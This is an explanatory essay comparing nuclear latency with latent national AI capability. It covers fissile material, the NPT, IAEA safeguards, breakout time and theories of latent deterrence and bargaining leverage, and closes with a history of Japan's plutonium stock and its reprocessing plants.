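# Nuclear Latency and Latent National AI Capability: Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

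## What nuclear latency means, and why it is compared with AI

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Japan is the usual example. It has no nuclear weapons, but its large nuclear power industry has reactors, fuel plants and engineers that a weapons program would also need. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) counts 33 countries that have developed the most sensitive nuclear technology at some point since the 1940s. In almost every year of the nuclear age, far more countries were able to build weapons than had built them. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, only ten of the 33 went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled them. Thirteen never got beyond making gram quantities of bomb material in a laboratory.

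If a country could build a decisive technology quickly but has not, its rivals might hold back for fear of prompting it to build. They might relax, believing that a country that has refrained for decades intends to keep doing so. Or they might try to stop it while they still can.

People have recently begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence. A few countries have many of the resources needed to build a leading AI model (chips, money, engineers) but do not have one. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are among them, and all three have a long nuclear history.

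### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons that split other atoms. The two kinds that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs naturally in a form that a weapon can use. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), a primer from the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the lack of such material as the main constraint on building a bomb. A country can get fissile material in two ways.

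One is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier version of the same element, and separating the two is difficult and expensive. Gas centrifuges, the machines that most worry governments, do it by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically burn uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. At 20 percent the material counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Most of the work comes at the lower percentages, which is why a stockpile at 60 percent causes alarm. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says that going from 20 or 60 percent to weapons grade takes relatively little additional effort.

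The other route is reprocessing. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel, mixed with waste so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium chemically. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers this easier than enrichment because it separates different elements rather than two versions of the same element. The separated plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or, potentially, in weapons.

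Every step of the nuclear fuel cycle has a peaceful use, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, points out, and no step by itself shows that a government intends to build weapons. Engineers can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make weapons material, and a plant that recycles reactor fuel produces plutonium whatever its owner intends. Latency exists because of this overlap, which lets a country acquire most of the hard part of a bomb program while only generating electricity.

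The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs around the world, uses a unit called the "significant quantity" to decide how closely to watch them. Its glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

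The IAEA uses these numbers to plan inspections. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) argues that many people mistake them for the minimum that a bomb requires, and notes that the US Department of Energy, starting from different assumptions, works with 4 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the figure would mean roughly doubling the inspections, at an agency that Moore describes as chronically short of money. Member states therefore have budgetary reasons to keep the current figure, regardless of how little plutonium a bomb needs.

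The form of a state's nuclear material matters as much as the amount. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else built and tested would need one to three weeks to turn purified plutonium compounds into weapon components, one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Neighboring states would therefore have much less warning if the plutonium had already been separated from spent fuel.

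### The treaty and the inspectors

Most of the rules come from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspection (Article III). In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate toward disarmament.

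Nearly every state has joined the bargain, but it is under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties at 191 and reports that the review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row.

The treaty leaves room for latency. It does not define "manufacture", and Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the negotiators understood this, and that many governments would renounce weapons only if they could keep the option for an emergency. This left a gray zone in which a country may stockpile weapons-usable material under inspection without violating the treaty. The negotiators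 were reassured by their belief that such material was hard to make, and harder to make in secret. Centrifuges have since spread, and an enrichment plant is now easier to build and hide than the negotiators expected in 1968.

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government declares its material and the plants that hold it. The agency audits the records, visits the sites, and uses seals, cameras and samples to check that nothing has gone missing. In 2024 the IAEA did this for 190 states, with more than 3,000 verification visits and other activities in the field. Most states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for undeclared material. If they find nothing suspicious, the agency can issue its strongest finding, the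 "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It did so for 75 states in 2024, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same total for 2025. The European Union also noted that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium because Iran had not cooperated.

Even the strongest verdict covers only where nuclear material is now, so neighboring countries cannot use it to predict what the government will decide next year. Levite and Dalton observe that no international body has a formal mandate to check the other parts of a weapons program, such as warhead design or missiles.

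### From latency to the threshold

Writers often use the terms for levels of nuclear capability short of a bomb interchangeably. Levite and Dalton try to distinguish them on a timescale, though all the times are rough estimates.

| Position | Time from a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than two years | General technical capacity, with no orientation toward weapons |
| Hedging | More than six months | An option created on purpose, which it can still reverse |
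| Threshold | Three to six months | A program covering fissile material, basic weapon design and means of delivery |
| Past the threshold | Weeks, down to hours | Finished components that it has not yet put together |

The scale combines capability and intent, and assumes that they rise together. A latent state, in this sense, is one that accumulated its abilities without meaning to create a weapons option. Countries do not always fit this assumption. Levite and Dalton think that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, which would put it near the threshold, but they also find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option, which would put it at the bottom of the scale. The mismatch is reversed in South Korea, where many politicians call for "nuclear latency" and say openly that they mean an ability to build weapons, which counts as hedging on this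 scale.

Fuhrmann and other scholars avoid the difficulty by using latency to mean the capability alone. That seems the better choice for comparing countries, because outsiders can count a country's plants but can only guess at its motives. Here, latency means the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built them, whatever the state intends. Hedging means deliberately building or keeping that option while holding back from making weapons. A threshold state is one that could make a first device within about three to six months of deciding to. Hedging states and threshold states are therefore both latent.

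### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a decision to go ahead and the finished capability. For nuclear programs, analysts usually count only the time needed to obtain enough fissile material for one weapon. They leave out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon and fit it to a missile or aircraft. Fuhrmann defends this focus by noting wide agreement that obtaining the material is by far the hardest step. Levite and Dalton add that it is also the step outsiders can best observe and measure. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium much more easily than they can judge the skill of a warhead design team.

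Iran shows that a country can be much closer to having enough enriched uranium for a weapon than to having the weapon itself. The first is more convenient to measure, but people want to know the second. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its uranium stockpile so that it would need at least a year to enrich enough for one weapon. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put that time at "probably less than one week". But a State Department official had told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that the remaining work on a weapon would take Iran about a year. In 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an estimate of "several months" without explaining the assumptions behind it.

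These gaps also affect which countries are called threshold states. By the State Department's estimate, Iran had not reached a threshold of three to six months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio still called it a threshold state because it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and Levite and Dalton also treat it as one.

People who make such estimates also reason from different starting points. Insiders may promise faster progress than is technically feasible, as Iraqi scientists apparently did to Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts tend to reason from their own country's weapons program, which may be decades old and may have been far more cautious than a rushed program would be.

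The one-year breakout time for Iran was based on Iran using its declared plants, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had helped to structure the negotiations and win political support for the deal. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, gave a better reason for using it, which was that a year would leave time for an international response. Understood that way, breakout time measures how long other countries have to act, and a short one can frighten them even when the country is still far from having a bomb.

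### The comparison with AI

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best in the world at the time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning both the computing work and the chips that do it, as well as electricity, data, money and skilled people. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt these open-weight models. A country has latent AI capability if it has no frontier or near-frontier model now but could build one quickly if it decided to.

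The term "latency" has already been carried over from nuclear weapons to AI. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, which American and Chinese developers dominate. They cite an estimate that a fully independent European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. They say Europe instead needs "AI latency", the ability to produce a good-enough model fast if someone cuts off its access to the best ones. Their clearest nuclear precedent is Japan. The danger of losing access is real. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that in 2026 US export controls led the American company Anthropic to pull two of its models, Fable and Mythos.

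In Fuhrmann's account, nuclear latency gives a country influence over its rivals, who must consider the weapons it might build or might already have. Ward-Jackson and McBride give AI latency a different purpose. They mention deterrence, but nearly all of their argument is about insurance against losing a supplier, and the supplier a country is most likely to lose is an ally. A backup AI model that keeps hospitals and ministries running would be useful, but it is much less clear that it would deter a rival.

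Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are a harder test of the idea than Europe because they have their own nuclear histories. All three have depended on the United States for their security, but it has treated them differently. It consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 and, as Levite and Dalton note, has never given South Korea equivalent permission. Taiwanese officials quite explicitly sought threshold status in the 1970s and 1980s. Today factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need, and Japanese companies supply materials and machines to the whole industry. As with nuclear technology, the United States both protects them and decides what they may have.

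The comparison is weak in at least two ways. A bomb design from 1945 would still destroy a city, but the best AI models keep improving, so a country that needs a year to match today's best model will finish a year behind. Whether that is good enough depends on what it wants the model for. AI also has no counterpart to the NPT or the IAEA, so governments don't have to declare their chips, and inspectors have no equivalent for compute of the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Chips are the obvious equivalent of fissile material because they are scarce and outsiders can count them. But a model's finished weights, unlike plutonium, can be sent across a border as a file.

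## How latent capability is supposed to bring influence, and what the evidence shows

It is not obvious how the ability to build nuclear weapons could deter anyone, since a country without them cannot threaten to use one tomorrow. Fuhrmann gives the fullest answer so far in the theory chapter of his book, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. He starts with three requirements for any deterrent threat: the country making it must be able to hurt the other side, there must be some chance that it would, and the other side must believe it will escape punishment if it holds back. Fuhrmann takes the third requirement from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the gunman does not shoot people who stop.

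Countries with nuclear weapons can usually expect others to believe their promise not to strike a rival that cooperates, because hardly anyone expects an unprovoked nuclear strike in peacetime. A country that might be developing a bomb has more trouble making its promise of restraint believable. Its rival may suspect that it will build the bomb anyway, in which case the rival gains nothing by cooperating.

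### Threatening with a weapon that does not exist yet

Fuhrmann distinguishes three kinds of threat, including deterrence by proliferation, in which a country threatens to build nuclear weapons if someone challenges it. The punishment is the arming itself, so the country need not threaten to use the weapons. This can still hurt the challenger, because a nuclear-armed rival is much harder to invade or overthrow and may take more risks, and every new arsenal adds to the chance of an accident. The leader who provoked the other country into arming may also suffer politically at home. President Nasser of Egypt tried this kind of threat in 1961, when he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. It did not work. Most observers believe that Israel had assembled its first bomb by 1967, and Egypt never built one.

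In deterrence by delayed attack, a country threatens to build a bomb after the fighting starts and use it before the war ends. Fuhrmann points out that even nuclear powers tend to think about using their weapons late in a war, when it is going badly. President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 came about four years after American combat troops entered Vietnam, and a country with the right plants could build a bomb in much less time. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Governments rarely make this threat openly, but in 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia would lead it to arm and set off a third world war.

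Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals being unsure whether a country already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device to use against his troops. Saddam had none, although he had begun a crash program the previous August and hoped for a weapon by April. The American-led coalition attacked anyway and won before April. The episode shows, as Fuhrmann argues, how doubt enters a general's calculations, but the doubt did not prevent the war.

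### Why such threats often fail, and what helps

The obvious weakness is the delay before a country could build a bomb. Leaders may not think far enough ahead to see that attacking a non-nuclear country could end with that country having a bomb. If they do see it, they may expect to win first. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear country today could assemble a bomb quickly enough to deter an invasion of that kind. People also care less about harm that comes later. This weakens deterrence by proliferation most, since a leader who provokes another country into arming may have left office by the time it succeeds, whereas a nuclear attack would be terrible even if it came a year later.

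Carrying out the threat would also badly hurt the country that makes it. That country would have to pay for the weapons, probably face sanctions, and perhaps lose allies it depends on. It can carry out the threat only once, because a country that has built nuclear weapons rarely gives them up. Rivals know this and may decide that the country is bluffing.

Trying to gain influence through latent capability can also backfire. A rival that fears a future bomb may attack while it still can, or start building its own.

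Fuhrmann offers a partial remedy for each of these problems. To shorten the delay, a country needs enrichment or reprocessing plants, and its rivals need to know about them. Of the eighteen countries that have tried to build gas centrifuges for enrichment, only seven succeeded, taking an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one. Because the plants are expensive and attract foreign pressure, building them also shows that a government is serious about keeping its options open. A program this advanced is also harder to destroy, since it usually has many sites, some of its equipment can be moved or hidden, and its scientists can rebuild what a raid destroys. Bombing a working plant might also spread radioactive material.

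In Fuhrmann's theory, a country can have the skills to build a bomb and get no influence from them because other governments aren't thinking about them. He illustrates this by comparing Belgium and Argentina. In the early 1980s, each could probably have built a bomb in about the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. But Argentina was enriching uranium, while a reprocessing plant in Belgium had stopped operating in 1974. Other governments worried about Argentina, and Fuhrmann finds no sign that they worried about Belgium.

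A threat to build a bomb is more believable when the stakes are high. Nobody could have believed that Japan would build one because Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace in January 2006, but the threat would be more believable in response to an invasion. Latency should therefore do little to deter the small incidents that make up most friction between rivals.

To avoid provoking an attack or an arms race, a country must show restraint by convincing others that it will not arm unless forced to. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, calls a program unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build the bomb, treats it as a high priority with broad domestic support, and has no intention of turning back. Anything less counts as restrained, even if politicians sometimes entertain the idea. For a country that has the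 plants and faces high stakes, his theory predicts the following.

| | Restrained program | Unrestrained program |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | Possible | Unlikely, because rivals expect a bomb anyway |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | Possible | Possible |
| Deterrence by doubt | Unlikely, because rivals believe there is no bomb | Possible |
| Preventive attack or arms race | Unlikely | Possible |

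Restraint therefore has a drawback, because the better a country reassures its rivals, the more certain they are that it has no bomb today. Restraint also does little to dissuade a rival that has other reasons to arm. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to make South Korea more interested in having its own bomb, but it tested anyway because it was more worried about the United States.

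### What the statistics show

To test the theory, Fuhrmann worked for several years with nuclear engineers at Texas A&M University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to establish which countries had these plants and when. They identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites. He codes a country as partly latent if it has only laboratory work that produces far too little material for one bomb, and as fully latent if it has a pilot or commercial plant that could make enough for one or more. By Lodgaard's count, only ten countries reached full latency and stopped there, which is a small sample for a general claim.

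Fuhrmann's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, tests four outcomes: fatal military disputes, international crises, similarity of foreign policy, and the number of American troops in a country. Separate chapters cover preventive attacks and whether rivals build their own weapons.

In a December 2024 talk about the book, he explained the test of foreign policy. He measured how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He then compared the change after one country in a pair gained enrichment or reprocessing with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither had done so. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the pairs, such as geography. When the newly latent country had a restrained program, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 percent closer over at least the next six years. When it was racing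 for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 percent further apart.

The book's other results are consistent with this. Restrained latent countries had fewer crises, their rivals were less likely to arm, and those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. Unrestrained programs brought less reliable deterrence, arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

Fuhrmann estimated the effect on violence more directly in an earlier working paper, presented at Columbia University in 2018. He used data on 170 countries over the same period and compared each country with itself before and after it became latent. Latency cut the chance of being the target of a violent military dispute in a given year by 3.32 percentage points, a large drop given that most countries avoid such disputes in most years. It had no effect on nonviolent disputes, as one would expect if the threat works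 only when the stakes are high. Nuclear technology that could not produce bomb material had no effect on attacks either. This helps rule out the possibility that nuclear industry is just a sign of a rich and stable country, since ordinary reactors should then have shown the same benefit.

But Mehta and Whitlark (2017) asked nearly the same question in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* and got the opposite answer. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency invites coercion without producing deterrence. They expected Iran's enrichment program to do the country's economy and security more harm than good.

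Fuhrmann replies that their test was unfair because it did not separate the conditions in which latency should work from those in which it should fail. He makes the same objection to an earlier study of his own. The reply is reasonable, because if restraint helps and racing hurts, an average over both could easily be zero or negative. But the test then depends on coding restraint correctly, and Fuhrmann admits that this is where his data are weakest. His theory is about what a latent country's rivals believed, but he coded what the country was doing, and even Israeli officials disagree about what Iran intends. He had planned a mostly statistical book but wrote mostly case studies, and he describes the statistics as secondary.

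Cause and effect are also hard to separate because countries do not become latent at random. South Korea started its weapons program after a series of North Korean attacks, and Iran started its own during the war with Iraq. If countries seek the bomb when they are in most danger, latent countries will tend to have more conflicts than others, and a simple comparison will make latency look useless. But danger also tends to subside after it peaks, so comparing conflict before and after latency will make latency look responsible for a calm that would have come anyway. Restraint raises a similar problem, because it is easier for a country whose relations with its rivals are improving.

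American alliances make the effect of latency even harder to isolate. Many latent countries have been allies of the United States, which protects them and discourages them from building nuclear weapons. If such a country has few crises, the reason may be the American guarantee rather than its latency. Comparing the country with its own past does not solve this problem if the alliance grew stronger over the same years as its nuclear capability.

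The case studies give more direct evidence of what leaders thought. Fuhrmann found a 1978 Brazilian National Security Council document stating that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and a 1987 Spanish newspaper report that officials in Madrid saw their nuclear plants as a deterrent against North African countries. This is good evidence that governments believe in latent deterrence, but weaker evidence that they are right, because leaders who decide not to attack seldom leave a record of why. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) concluded that latency could be both harmful and beneficial, and that people knew very little about it.

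Some older critics rejected the whole idea when they debated a 1984 proposal by the disarmament campaigner Jonathan Schell, under which nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads and rely on being able to rebuild them. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought this would start a race to rearm at the first sign of trouble. His objection has less force when nine countries have nuclear weapons and a few others could build them, since a small country that built them first would not dominate anyone. It still applies to two rivals that are both latent.

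### When countries attack nuclear programs

Preventive attacks are better documented than successful deterrence because an attack is a visible event. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear plants or seriously considered it. They found eighteen cases in which a country seriously considered an attack. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. The risk of retaliation and the prospect of international condemnation did not hold attackers back, contrary to what many had argued.

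*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which Fuhrmann wrote before the recent strikes on Iran, gives the history behind these findings. Countries had attacked nuclear sites or materials in non-nuclear countries more than a dozen times since 1941, mostly during wars that were already under way. A country was more likely to be attacked if it had a history of violent conflict with the attacker or an authoritarian government. Israel, which had fought wars against Iraq and Syria, bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. It did not attack Algeria's program, although Algeria was unfriendly and may have wanted a bomb. Every non-nuclear country that was attacked was undemocratic, even though many democracies had considered or built the bomb. Fuhrmann considers an attack between military allies almost unthinkable.

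International inspection did not protect these sites. Osiraq was under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr that a West German company was helping to build. Osiraq and the Syrian reactor were each the one plant their country's program depended on, so a single raid could set the program back. Attackers also tend to strike before a plant starts running, because bombing a running reactor could spread radiation. A country is therefore in most danger when it is close to finishing its first important plant and does not yet have a second.

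The individual cases fit the statistics less neatly, because fear of the consequences did sway some governments. The United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, and decided against it partly because of the harm a war would do. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute, and India's leaders feared condemnation abroad. With only eighteen cases, a statistical test can easily miss such an effect, so the result doesn't show that retaliation never matters.

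### Using the threat to arm as a bargaining chip

Countries with latent nuclear capability also use their programs to get things they do not have. Political scientists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which aims only to keep things as they are. According to *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017), Italian officials during the Cold War threatened to keep their civilian nuclear program free of restrictions in order to get more military help through NATO, and Japanese officials did the same to get back Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. North Korea demanded energy assistance in the early 1990s in return for not making plutonium. Others started bargaining only after being caught. Libya, for example, gave up its secret centrifuges in 2003 in exchange for relief from sanctions.

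A country that bargains this way has to convince others that it will build the bomb if it does not get what it wants, and that it will not build the bomb if it does. Volpe argues that progress toward a weapon makes the threat more believable but the promise less so.

A country with too little nuclear capability cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb. If it is ten years from producing any plutonium, the United States has little reason to make concessions, since it has a decade to block equipment sales or wait for a new government. A country with too much capability can make a believable threat, but American officials will doubt its promise to stop, suspecting that it means to take the concession and finish the bomb anyway. To convince them otherwise, it must give up something valuable, such as plants it spent years building, and it may lose more than it gains from the concession. In an interview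 about his 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe describes the result as an upside-down U, with the most leverage in the middle and little at either end. Based on case studies of Japan, South Korea, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, he places the "sweet spot" around the point where a country becomes able to produce fissile material. A handful of cases can make such a curve plausible, but they cannot show precisely where leverage starts to fall.

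Fuhrmann disagrees about the downward part because he thinks being closer to a bomb is generally better. He thinks even a country with large plants can reassure others by joining and obeying the NPT and staying away from work on warheads. Volpe accepts that such agreements signal restraint but thinks making them convincing requires too much of a country once it has produced fissile material.

Much of this disagreement arises because Fuhrmann and Volpe study different threats. A country that wants to deter an invasion by threatening a delayed nuclear attack must be able to build a bomb quickly, and its enemy's trust matters less. If it instead wants concessions from an ally, it is threatening only to arm, so the ally must believe that concessions will stop it. Fuhrmann agrees with Volpe on this point, since his theory also holds that deterrence by proliferation fails when others think the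 bomb is inevitable. They still disagree about whether a country with large plants can be trusted not to arm, and Japan is the best case for examining that question.

Fuhrmann's finding about American troops supports Volpe's general claim, because the United States seems to send more soldiers when an ally gets closer to a bomb. But a growing threat from a neighbor could explain both the ally's move toward nuclear technology and the arrival of troops, without any bargaining. The leverage also depends on American opposition to new nuclear powers. Fuhrmann notes that President Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of Japanese nuclear weapons. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer get anything from the United States by threatening to build them.

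### Three predictions for the cases

Latency should deter when a country has working enrichment or reprocessing plants that its rivals know about, when its survival or something close to it is at stake, and when the war would last longer than the country needs to build a bomb. On this basis, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) still ranks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands among the countries best placed to gain from latency. South Korea should gain less because it has done only laboratory work. If the prediction is right, there should be some evidence, beyond statements by Japanese officials, that Chinese or North Korean leaders acted more cautiously toward Japan because of its plants.

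Nuclear latency should reassure others when the country accepts limits that it could not break without being noticed and harming its own interests, and when others can see why it would prefer to stay unarmed. An American security guarantee gives it a reason to do so, because building a bomb would put the guarantee at risk. Reassurance should weaken if the guarantee starts to look unreliable, even if the country has changed nothing at its nuclear plants. The same program may also reassure some audiences but not others, such as Washington but not Beijing.

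Preventive pressure is anything done, from refusing loans to bombing, to stop a state from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Pressure should be heaviest shortly before a country completes its first plant for making bomb material, and again later if others think it is racing for a weapon. Its form should depend on who applies it. An enemy with a history of war may use force, as Israel did against Iraq. An ally will threaten to withdraw its protection, money or nuclear fuel, as the United States did when South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s. Pressure from allies has mattered far more than force for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but data on air strikes leave it out.

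## Japan: how inspection and alliance made a large plutonium stock acceptable

At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 9.9 tonnes was in Japan and the rest was in Britain and France, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office. No other country without nuclear weapons reports nearly as much. At the end of 2024, Germany reported practically none, Belgium less than 50 kilograms and Switzerland less than 2 kilograms.

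The United States worked to keep reprocessing out of South Korea and Taiwan, yet in 1988 it gave Japan advance permission to reprocess for thirty years. Japanese governments stress their openness. Inspectors monitor the plants, and the Cabinet Office publishes the country's plutonium accounts every year. This openness explains part of the difference in treatment, but the timing does not fit that explanation well.

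### The studies of 1968 to 1970

After China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told American officials that Japan should have one too. But in 1967 he publicly announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let anyone bring them in. Meanwhile, his government was studying what Japan would give up by forgoing them.

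The Cabinet's research office gave the question to a small group of academics, who wrote a technical report in 1968 and a strategic and diplomatic one in 1970. In the first, they judged that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily once it had a reprocessing plant, which it did not yet have, but that missiles and guidance systems would be harder. In the second, they argued that a few hydrogen bombs could destroy Japan because its people and industry are crowded into a small part of its territory, while a small Japanese arsenal could not threaten China or the Soviet Union with comparable damage. Building one would also alarm the neighbors, leave Japan isolated and divide the public. The group concluded that Japan should not build nuclear weapons.

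None of these reasons involves inspection. They would have given foreigners good grounds to believe in Japanese restraint, but the study stayed secret until the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed it in 1994.

Other officials wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan do without them for the time being, maintain the economic and technical potential to make them, and prevent interference with that potential. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the Defense Agency in 1970, later wrote that an internal study had estimated that building them would take five years and about 200 billion yen, but that Japan had nowhere to test a bomb. The 1969 paper is the best documentary evidence that some officials valued civilian nuclear technology partly for its military potential, although ministries write many planning papers that nobody acts on.

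### Tokai and the American consent

Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. By then a state corporation had built a French-designed reprocessing plant at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, and was preparing to start it. The plant's fuel had come from the United States, and under a 1968 agreement Japan could reprocess that fuel only if both governments found that safeguards would be effective.

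India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor obtained for peaceful purposes. President Carter took office in January 1977 wanting to stop the spread of plutonium, and in April he shelved commercial reprocessing in the United States and urged other countries to reconsider it. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda objected strongly. Japan had almost no fuel of its own, and it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised members peaceful nuclear technology.

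Carter's officials wanted Japan to change the Tokai plant so that its plutonium would always come out mixed with uranium. A joint team of experts studied the alternatives that summer, and in September the two governments compromised. Tokai could start operating as built, but only for two years and with no more than 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel. In return, Japan postponed a plant for converting the product into pure plutonium oxide and let the IAEA test new monitoring equipment at Tokai.

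Washington then extended the permission several times. When Japan did build a conversion plant, its engineers designed it to mix the plutonium solution with uranium before turning it into powder. Partly for this reason, most of the plutonium now in Japan is mixed oxide (MOX), which is also used in reactor fuel.

The agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced these repeated negotiations with advance consent. For thirty years Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel at listed plants, ship it to Britain and France for reprocessing, and use the plutonium. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent if it saw a serious increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. It could also demand the return of what it had supplied if Japan exploded a nuclear device.

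The nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States continued automatically in 2018, as its text provided. Neither government signed a new one, although the extension is usually called a renewal. Either side can now end the agreement on six months' notice, so Japan's permission to reprocess spent fuel is less secure and the United States has slightly more leverage over Japan's nuclear industry.

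### A stock without a use

Japan had meant to burn its plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they consume. The prototype, Monju, leaked sodium in 1995, hardly ran again, and lost government support in 2016. Japanese utilities had sent spent fuel to Britain and France under long contracts, and the plants there went on separating plutonium whether or not Japan had a reactor that could use it. Japan's fallback was to burn the plutonium in ordinary power reactors as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. Scandals over falsified records delayed that plan, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 nearly every Japanese reactor shut down for years.

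As a result, the stock has hardly changed in size in two decades. The Japan Times (2005) reported 43.1 tonnes at the end of 2004, 37.4 of them overseas. Since then, the amount inside Japan has grown from under 6 tonnes to nearly 10.

Tokai no longer adds to the stock. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state research body that owns it, decided in 2014 to scrap the plant because the safety rules adopted after Fukushima were too hard to meet, The Japan Times (2018) reported. A far larger replacement at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, still has not opened. *Rokkasho redux* (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that construction began in 1993 with completion due in 1997, and that trial runs from 2006 to 2008 showed problems in the process that seals the waste in glass. Completion was postponed for the twenty-seventh time in August 2024. One reason was an unfinished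 review of how the ground under the plant would behave in an earthquake, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

The current deadline for completion is the end of March 2027, and few people seem to expect the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, to meet it. Aomori's governor said it "will definitely be delayed", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), while the government's chief spokesman maintained that the date had not changed. Saitama Shimbun (2026) reported that the company finished explaining its design to the regulator in June, more than half a year late, and needed another three or four months to prepare a corrected application. In July an official of the national energy agency conceded to the governor that completion might slip. On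 September 7 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) was still telling the company to keep working on the application.

So for now Japan has a large stock of plutonium and no industrial plant that can add to it. It does have a commercial centrifuge plant, also at Rokkasho, which enriches uranium for reactor fuel.

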